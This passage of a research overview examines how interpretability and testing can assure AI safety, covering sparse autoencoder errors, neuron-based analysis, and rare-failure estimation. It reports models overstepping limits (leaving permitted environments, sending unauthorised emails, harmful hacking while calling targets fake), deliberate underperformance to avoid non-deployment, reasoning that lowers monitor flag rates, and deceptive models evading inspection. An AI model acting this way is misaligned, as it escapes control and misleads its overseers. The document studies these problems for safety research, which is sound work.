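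This hints that the model had doubts it didn't express, but 19% is hard to interpret without the rate for a run that really was simulated. Explanations of 4% of its reassuring answers to follow-up questions also mentioned rationalisation. Anthropic suggests an innocent reading, that the autoencoder may only have described the text, since the answers really did argue for continuing. The internal research model showed a similar signal in 10 of 210 answers where it continued, and no reliable signal where it admitted the targets were real and stopped. This comparison doesn't rule out the innocent reading, because a model that stops doesn't need to argue for continuing. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence and trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers more.

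### Causes and remaining uncertainty

Anthropic found no single root cause. Many training tasks take place in simulations, which may make models too likely to assume they are in one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that nothing was real, though this became rarer as training went on.

The evidence is better for one training decision. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that rewarded accepting a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. It released the second, which employees found more usable. In a later experiment, two models continued training from the same checkpoint. Biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 with a broader set of such tasks and 4.1 in the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 with 10 the worst. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed.

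The same recklessness appears outside hacking exercises. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use. Anthropic found that when models could not finish simulated engineering tasks within their permitted environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

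In simulated versions of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only in runs where their output correctly described the environment as fake. These rates therefore don't measure how often the models would act this way against real systems. The evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

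### Wrongly excusing and wrongly accusing

Anthropic's July diagnosis shows how explaining an action by a disposition can excuse too much. Every disposition has a trigger, and investigators who find the trigger can easily blame it. The misconfigured network made the attacks possible, but repairing it would not have changed how Mythos 5 treats evidence of harm. A model's own explanation can mislead an automated monitor in the same way. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

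Explaining an action by a goal can lead to the opposite error. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, studied models that deliberately scored badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would prevent their deployment. DeepSeek R1's reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. Changes meant to clarify the user's intent reduced the behaviour from 60.5% to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to 0% in o3. These changes also made the passage about deployment less prominent, so they may have weakened a self-preservation motive as well as correcting a misunderstanding. A gradual fall in the behaviour as instructions become more explicit fits either explanation, as a comment on *Why did my model do that?* acknowledges.

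Mythos 5 could also be wrongly accused of gathering resources for its own ends, because it spent hours looking for accounts and money. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

Neither "misalignment" nor "mistake", as defined earlier, fits Mythos 5 well, because both depend on what it knew. Even with more evidence, there may be no single answer to whether it knew. In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Jack Lindsey suggests that one circuit in a model could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. Calling Mythos 5 reckless doesn't require settling what it knew. When it conceded some chance of real harm, often around 10%, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of cases and took back the concession in 56%.

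## Measuring what the map leaves out

Part of the evidence about what Mythos 5 believed came from natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variation in activations. The cause of an action could easily lie in the part they miss. Researchers have studied this kind of unexplained part most closely in sparse autoencoders, where it is a separate term in an equation.

### How a small error can decide an action

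A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε.

Each dᵢ is a direction from the feature dictionary, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the fᵢ are zero. The error ε is whatever the other terms fail to reproduce. Researchers usually report its size as the share of variance explained,

1 − E‖ε‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E means an average over many tokens. In 2024, Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model at the time. They explained at least 65% of the variance.

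Suppose a coding agent's activations have a total variance of 100. The activation along a direction v is 10 in the one context out of a thousand where the agent detects that nobody is logging its actions, and 0 in all others. The agent deletes files without asking whenever this activation is above 5. The signal's variance is 0.001 × 0.999 × 10², or about 0.1. A dictionary that explains 90% of the total variance has an error variance of 10, so it can miss this signal completely, and the omission will account for only about 1% of its error. Even a dictionary that explains 99.9% of the variance could miss it.

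If researchers ran the agent on the reconstruction instead of the real activation, the reading along v would always be 0 and the agent would never delete files without asking. It would behave normally in 999 contexts out of 1,000, but the dictionary would explain none of the deletions. If later layers ignore everything else in the error, a dictionary that captured v but explained only 80% of the variance would explain the agent's behavior better.

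In practice, the errors disrupt the model's predictions. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing activations in GPT-2 with their reconstructions changed its predictions at least twice as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. Later work found that the errors were about as disruptive as random movements of the same size that followed the natural spread of the activations.

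### Running the model on its reconstruction

A stronger test than variance is to replace h with its reconstruction at one layer, let the rest of the network run, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers have often reported the result as the share of loss recovered,

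(L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal loss, L̂ is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the score is 9.8/10, or 98%. The score is so high mainly because setting the activation to zero wrecks the model.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, asked instead how much training compute the lost performance corresponded to. The last improvements in loss take far more compute than the first ones. Suppose loss falls with training compute C as 1.7 + kC^(−0.15), which is roughly the shape of published estimates. Getting from 2.2 to 2.0 shrinks the part of the loss above 1.7 from 0.5 to 0.3, which takes (0.5/0.3)^(1/0.15), or about 30, times as much compute. With the 98% dictionary in place, the model would therefore be about as good as one trained with a thirtieth of the compute.

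Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of its compute. Nanda replied that he usually reports the plain change in loss, because the right scaling curve for converting loss to compute is hard to find for a given model. OpenAI estimated that a dictionary of 16 million features reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. These figures are for a single layer, and studying circuits of features requires reconstructing several layers at once.

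Loss is still an average, so it reveals the coding agent's problem no better than variance does. The substitution changes what the agent does in one context out of a thousand, which barely affects the average. To test whether a dictionary explains a particular disposition, researchers would have to make the substitution on prompts that trigger it and compare P(B | C) before and after. For the coding agent, the rate of deletion would fall from 100% to 0%. They could then add parts of ε back until the deletions returned. They should also try random errors of the same size, in case any error that large stops the deletions.

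### Why features go missing

Some concepts are too rare for a dictionary to learn. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features but covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though the model could list them all. Anthropic estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, and a trigger for harmful behaviour could easily be that rare.

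Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but may not eliminate it. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, and over 90% of the variation in its length. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. The unpredicted half of the error seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, so Engels and colleagues suspected that it was a different kind of error, which adding features might not remove.

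A dictionary can also spread one concept across several features. In 2023, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one had three, including one for digits and one for letters. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. An auditor who finds one of the three and thinks it covers all base64 text will overlook the other two.

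*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the training penalty discourages using two features where one will do. Training can therefore add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leave the general feature off for that word. The general feature then looks like a reliable detector but has an unintended exception. A feature for deception could similarly miss one kind of lie. David Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024 and confirmed it in hundreds of sparse autoencoders. They found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it. Crosscoders, which compare two models, can produce misleading features for similar reasons.

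Splitting would matter less if it eventually ended at a natural set of basic units. Patrick Leask and colleagues found no sign that it does in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added new information, while others described information the smaller dictionary already had in finer detail. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary for GPT-2. It rebuilt a feature for Einstein from features for scientists, Germany and famous people. With about four components per feature, it explained about 55% of the variation in the directions. A feature in a large dictionary can therefore be a compound, and whether to count "Einstein" as one entry in the map or several depends on what the map is for.

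The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both autoencoders. If an auditor finds no feature for a worrying trait, training another autoencoder from different starting values might produce one.

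Some structure doesn't fit in a single direction. Another 2024 paper led by Engels found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as points around a circle, and that changing a point's position on the circle changes the answers to questions such as which month is four months after May. Llama answered 143 of 144 such questions about months correctly. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and the other days follow at equal steps. A reading along Monday's direction is then the cosine of the angle, which is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A dictionary with seven unrelated features, one for each day, could rebuild every activation perfectly but would omit the order of the days, which the model needs for the calculation.

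All of these problems remain when researchers trace a circuit from features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way of evaluating such circuits, in which the diagram can include the error as a separate component if its estimated effect on the answer is large enough. The diagram then shows that something in the error mattered, but not what it was. In 2025, Anthropic replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with features, leaving out the errors, and the resulting model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The team also said that tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried on its larger models.

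### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, after a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind reported an experiment on using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The detectors had to work on jailbreak prompts unlike those in their training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single feature from the autoencoder's dictionary could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

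The team also trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations, with no limit on the number of features. It too generalised much worse than a probe on the real activations, so the dictionary had lost some information about harmful intent, which was left in ε. This finding is more useful than a variance-explained score because it concerns a property that somebody wanted to detect.

Arora and colleagues similarly note that methods trained on labelled examples often beat dictionaries at practical tasks. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) note in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* that sparse autoencoders often perform poorly in causal evaluations.

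However, Anthropic still described them in 2026 as valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Its researchers typically find transcripts in which a model did something worrying and then look for important features that were active. An incomplete dictionary is still useful for this, because researchers can test any feature they find by steering. They go wrong when they treat the lack of a suspicious feature as evidence that nothing suspicious is there.

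### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary can also contain features that reveal nothing about what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the scientists had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. With 1,000 tests and a threshold of 5%, about 50 will look significant even when there is no real effect.

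The paper repeats the experiment with BERT, an older language model, using random weights so that the network has learned nothing. When the network processes 300 sentences from film reviews, many patterns in its activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but some similar results are harder to dismiss. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, and methods for finding circuits can produce explanations for random networks.

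A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a dictionary can have a feature that is active on "wonderful", and a probe can learn that "wonderful" usually means a good review. The feature has a sensible label and the probe is accurate, but the network contributed only a scrambled copy of its input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights, and counting only what the trained network adds. For example, if a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and 72% accurate on the random one, training accounts for at most 8 points. For probing, the paper finds that this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many other effects substantially smaller. Researchers can also reset a single block to find out where in the network a feature arises, or use a partly trained version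 to find out when it arises during training.

A random control can't distinguish between several explanations that fit a trained network equally well. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests whenever either of two circuits, A or B, is active, and both respond to the same requests. One researcher keeps A, fixes everything else at its average activation and still sees refusals, so she reports A as the explanation. Another does the same with B. Either circuit is sufficient for refusal, so disabling A won't remove it while B still works.

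Arora and colleagues use two measures that together reveal this. *Faithfulness* is the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers leave the circuit unchanged and fix everything else at its average. *Completeness* is the share that remains when they fix the circuit at its average and leave everything else unchanged, so despite the name, a complete circuit scores 0. Circuit A would score 1 on both, and its completeness score would show that something outside A can also produce refusals.

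### The case for going back to neurons

By 2026, some researchers had concluded that they should do without the dictionary. An MLP's output is already a sum,

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …,

in which aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds. This sum has no error term. Researchers had avoided it because neurons seemed unreadable. As Cammarata recounts, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project he started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

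Some of the evidence against using neurons as units of analysis came from measuring in the wrong place. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Earlier comparisons had used an MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as few components as a dictionary needed. The test covered only four sentence patterns, and small sets of neurons may not explain behavior such as deception as well as they explain grammar.

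Based on an audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job. Another 7% or so in the audit had two related jobs. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts have branched out from one concept, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The results depend heavily on how many weak activations he counts. Judging neurons by their strong activations, he estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures in the small samples he examined most closely. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor has to decide whether these all count as one concept. Some of its other seemingly unrelated activations turned out to be predictions that the next word was "boat", which the auditing tool had missed because it only used the preceding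 text.

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into groups of neurons called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. A language model that read a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. Its simulations of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

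The 95% figure is less impressive when the events are rare. If a neuron is active in one passage out of a thousand, and the 5% error rate applies equally to active and inactive passages, about 98% of the passages the description picks out will be false alarms. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it measures what the description contributes to the model's own predictions.

Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons add to the output. They claim that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, based on a rate of about 1% or less in the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both to an answer about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple. Its automatically generated description doesn't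 mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

Sparse autoencoders may have mostly recovered copies of neurons that already existed, according to a finding that *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) lists in its summary of Cammarata's essay.

### How much depends on the text and the model

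A neuron can appear to have only one role because researchers haven't tested it on text that would reveal another. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues studied responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second role related to tornadoes. If the second role accounted for one in a thousand strong activations, a researcher who checked 20 of those activations at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues more broadly that ordinary documents are the least informative test for safety researchers, who want to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The author suggests repeating the measurements on jailbreaks, nonsense text, system prompts, strange tokens known to disrupt models, and puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. The author also asks whether a description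 predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

The pruning result depends on the model and on what counts as a neuron. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but did not prune the one expert that is active on every token. When that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

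The same post extends the test to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token, but so many more neurons are available that the number needed still rises:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
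| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grows about twentyfold. The number matters more to someone who has to read the neurons. The router that assigns tokens to experts may also explain some of the tidiness. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons seemed selective partly because the router had already grouped similar tokens.

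Prominent researchers were also unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a researcher can have a label for nearly every neuron and still not know what the neurons compute together. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

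### Whether neurons shrink the remainder

Using neurons does remove one part of the remainder, which is rare concepts that a dictionary misses. A dictionary may never learn a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, but if the model has a neuron for it, that neuron is already in the list of neurons researchers can search. This could be why neuron readings helped an auditor find the model that mentioned Israeli food only in 2027. The list of neurons also stays the same between analyses, whereas two dictionaries trained on the same data can share less than a third of their features.

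Most of the other gaps remain in a different form. The sum over neurons covers only the MLPs, so it leaves out the attention heads that carry information between positions. If a model represents the weekdays as a circle spread over several neurons, the circle is no easier to see in a list of neurons than in a list of features. The map also leaves out the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off. On the scaling curve used earlier, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 would leave a model about as good as one trained with 31% of the compute. That would be better than the 10% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-4 dictionary, but the tests are of different kinds, because the pruned model uses the exact activations of the remaining neurons, whether or not anybody can say what those neurons do.

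For a fairer comparison, researchers would run the model with every neuron's activation replaced at once by the value predicted from its description. Tigges and colleagues got their 73% by replacing the strong activations of one neuron at a time, and the errors could build up across hundreds of thousands of neurons. The test should include models with a planted behaviour that appears only in rare contexts, and compare how often the behaviour occurs with the original activations, the simulated neurons and a dictionary's reconstruction. If the simulated neurons preserved the behaviour and the reconstruction lost it, the remainder would have become smaller where it matters for safety.

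## Judging how much assurance a map of dispositions can give

To show that a coding agent deletes failing tests under deadline pressure, a researcher can produce conversations in which it does so. It is much harder to show that no context will ever lead the agent to do something catastrophic, because that claim covers every prompt, file and web page the agent could read, and one counterexample refutes it. Even a perfect feature dictionary wouldn't be enough, because it would describe only what the model computed on the text it was given.

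The worst-case claim requires only that P(B | C) be negligible, not zero, because language models usually sample each token at random and the formula for the token probabilities never gives exactly zero.

### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 conversations at random from those that users have with the agent, and sees no catastrophic action. If the true rate per conversation is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

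(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000.

The true rate may well be zero, but the tests can't rule out any rate below the bound. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a billion conversations would contain 300,000 catastrophic actions. The tester would need about 3 billion clean tests to lower the bound to one in a billion.

Now suppose the agent does something catastrophic only when it meets a certain trigger, which occurs in one conversation in ten million. The chance that any of the 10,000 tests contains the trigger is about 0.1%, yet a billion conversations would contain it about 100 times. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that, in general, n random samples give almost no information about probabilities far below 1/n, because the estimate is nearly always zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

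The bound also holds only if real use resembles the tests. If someone publishes a jailbreak that contains the trigger, the trigger's frequency could rise from one in ten million to one in a thousand within days. The passage of time can also make real use differ from the tests. The model described earlier that brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027 would pass any number of tests that gave the correct date in 2026, then start to fail on 1 January 2027. Evaluation awareness weakens the bound too, since a model that recognises all 10,000 tests can behave well in them and still behave badly in real use.

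A map of dispositions improves on random testing when it identifies a likely trigger, because testers can then run thousands of prompts that contain it. For triggers nobody suspects, the map doesn't change the bound.

### Whether a known objective would have covered every context

Finding a mesa-objective seemed to offer a way around this limit. Suppose that in any situation s, a network always picks the action a that maximises U(T(s, a)), where T predicts the action's result and U scores that result. Anyone who knew U and knew that it never gives a catastrophe the highest score could conclude that the network would never deliberately choose one, even in situations nobody had tested.

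Assurance based on a network's learned objective depends on four premises: the network has only that objective, researchers have identified it correctly, it stays the same, and nothing else drives the network's actions.

Current language models seem unlikely to have a single objective. They rank outcomes differently when the same choice comes up in a school essay instead of on its own, and a persona may have goals that the default assistant lacks.

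A small mistake in reading the objective can matter a great deal, because the network's search tends to find the plans where the reading is wrong. The danger grows as the search improves. Suppose the researchers' description of U is right about all but one plan in a million, and the exceptions are disastrous plans that the real U scores very highly. A planner that compares 100 plans per decision would meet such an exception about once in 10,000 decisions. A planner that compares ten million would usually meet several in each decision and choose one of them.

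If editing an objective changed a model's behaviour, that would be good evidence that the objective had been read correctly, but edits can mislead. Neel Nanda gave an example in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Researchers had edited a language model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the model also gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. Later work showed that such an edit can override the old fact without replacing it. After a mention of the Eiffel Tower, an edited model might also say that Barack Obama was born in Rome.

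The objective isn't stable if further training changes it, or if an agent's own notes lead it to pursue something else. Other things besides the objective can also influence action. Leela's preference for safe moves overrode a correct look-ahead in thousands of chess puzzles, and a language model may have some agency outside its persona. Even if all four premises hold, a network with a harmless objective could cause a catastrophe by accident if its predictions were wrong.

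Each premise is a claim about the whole network. To establish that there is only one objective, for example, researchers have to rule out a second one anywhere in the network. That search is very hard, but it can be finished because a network has a fixed number of components. Finding an objective would therefore have had an advantage over a map of dispositions, since nobody can list all the inputs a network might receive.

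### What inspecting a whole model would require

Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency concerns a part of the model that researchers have picked, such as what a particular attention head does. Worst-case transparency concerns the whole model, including whether a given property exists anywhere in it. He lists eight levels of capability, roughly from easiest to hardest. Here, a "deceptive" model is one that behaves well in training in order to manipulate the training process.

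| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of a model's main components |
| 2 | Explain how those components developed during training |
| 3 | Use their tools as a training target for a component and really get the property the tools report |
| 4 | Tell whether a property exists anywhere in a model that isn't deceptive |
| 5 | Explain how such a property developed |
| 6 | Train a property into or out of the whole of a model that isn't deceptive |
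| 7 | Detect deception, and see how it developed, while the model tries to hide it |
| 8 | Train the deception away |

Levels 4 and 5 are less useful than they sound. A researcher at level 4 who finds nothing wrong can trust the result only if the model isn't deceptive, and checking that requires level 7. Hubinger thinks a deceptive model could evade inspection without knowing how the tools work, either by thinking about deception only rarely or by resolving to behave well until something very strange happens and reconsidering only then.

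Hubinger thinks solving alignment comes within reach at level 6, because that level allows *precursor checking*. Before any deception appeared, researchers would train the model to lack something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, rather than look for deception itself. This works only if deception does require it. Hubinger's own example may fail this condition, because a model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself and act as though it had a long plan.

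In 2022, he judged that there had been essentially no progress on level 3. Most entries in a map of dispositions are level 1 work. He recommended auditing games because they aim at level 4, which requires researchers to find a model's flaws reliably. Even the best published tool missed about four in ten of the flaws planted for *AuditBench*.

### Proofs built on explanations

Mathematical proof would give more certainty than any of these levels. Researchers can in principle prove any model's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but for a language model this would take longer than the age of the universe. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a model works makes the proof shorter.

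They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and activations of 32 numbers. The head gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copied whatever it attended to. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run them all as a check.

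The shorter proofs use this explanation to treat many inputs as one case. The proof has to assume the worst possible values for anything the explanation leaves out. If the model would still give the right answer under that assumption, it gives the right answer for every input in that case.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
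| Split the model into its three paths and check each one fully | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation within the paths | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input. But it leaves up to 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, so it would be useless as a guarantee against catastrophe. Sampling would give a tighter bound. With 10,000 random inputs, a tester could usually establish an accuracy above 99.8% at 95% confidence. The proof's advantage is that its bound is certain, rather than holding at 95% confidence.

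Proofs are hard to scale up because the unexplained parts of a model accumulate. Suppose 1,000 components each add an unexplained +1 or −1 to a score. If these contributions are independent, their total will nearly always be within 100 of zero. A proof that can't establish their independence has to allow for a total as large as 1,000. Gross and colleagues identify this as a central obstacle, because allowing for the worst case can quickly make a bound worthless even when the actual noise is small.

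Later work has extended the method to models that do modular addition and related algebra, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). More detailed explanations also gave better bounds for these models, but people have had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main barrier to using the method on larger models.

Other projects verify narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automated solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program over a stated set of inputs, and to produce a counterexample if it doesn't. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches four layers in a synthetic transformer and demonstrates a practical use on a model with 1,218 parameters.

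Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with real language models of up to about 2 billion parameters, but their verifier handles only one layer at a time. It bounds how far a feature dictionary's reconstruction can be from the real activation when someone rewords a sentence. Retraining a dictionary for GPT-2 lowered that bound by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which is sensitive to wording, and a verified map of such a model would have to include that sensitivity.

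### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a model's structure, without having to observe one. Such an estimate would be weaker than a proof and could be wrong, but it wouldn't require assuming the worst about every unexplained part of the model.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an explanation of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one, while estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million. The lower estimate depends on the explanation being right about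 independence. If a single cause produced all three conditions, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

Wu and Hilton tested such estimates on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose next tokens that the models output with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and measured those probabilities by running the models on more than 4 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs.

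One family of methods is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output common and then corrects for having done so:

P(B) = E_q[ p(x)/q(x) · 1_B(x) ],

where p(x) is the normal probability of input x and 1_B(x) is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise. Take the trigger that appears in one conversation in ten million, and suppose the agent always fails when it does. A tester could put it in half of the test conversations and give each failure a weight of 10⁻⁷/0.5. The average would be 10⁻⁷, the right answer, after very few runs.

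The other family, *activation extrapolation*, fits a distribution to ordinary activations and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the rare output. One version splits each activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, but it is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

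Both families of methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, so it fails when a trigger is too hard to find, and those are the triggers that worry people most. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that its estimates often fall to zero for the rarest outputs. Their own method moves through activation space in stages, so an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ might be split into nine steps of 10% each. It was less biased than recombining activations, which tends to overestimate. But when they penalised underestimates heavily, as someone worried about catastrophe would, recombining activations could score better. They also used small transformers, with up to four layers.

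Since then, the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on simpler networks, according to a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*. Its working conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is roughly that every network has an explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation could be as large as the network, and people might not be able to read it. If the programme succeeds, it could give developers strong assurance about a model even if nobody understands it.

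By the end of 2025, the centre had solved several problems about random geometry and made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a clearer success with a method that follows a summary of the activations (their averages, variances and higher-order correlations) from layer to layer without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. With the computation needed to draw N samples, it could also estimate some probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

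Those networks have about 330,000 weights, all random. Training creates structure that the method doesn't yet account for, and any dangerous disposition would be part of that structure. The centre also ran a public contest on larger networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the second phase, in which the networks were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and each entry had a computing budget equal to roughly 65,000 runs of the network.

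For powerful models, the Alignment Research Center hopes to watch structure form during training and pass it to the estimator as advice (*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). The estimator would also need a description of the inputs, so it would give a probability over those inputs, not a claim about every context. The centre's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests describing the process that a team of attackers uses to produce inputs. The estimate would then be the chance that the attackers succeed, even if they never have.

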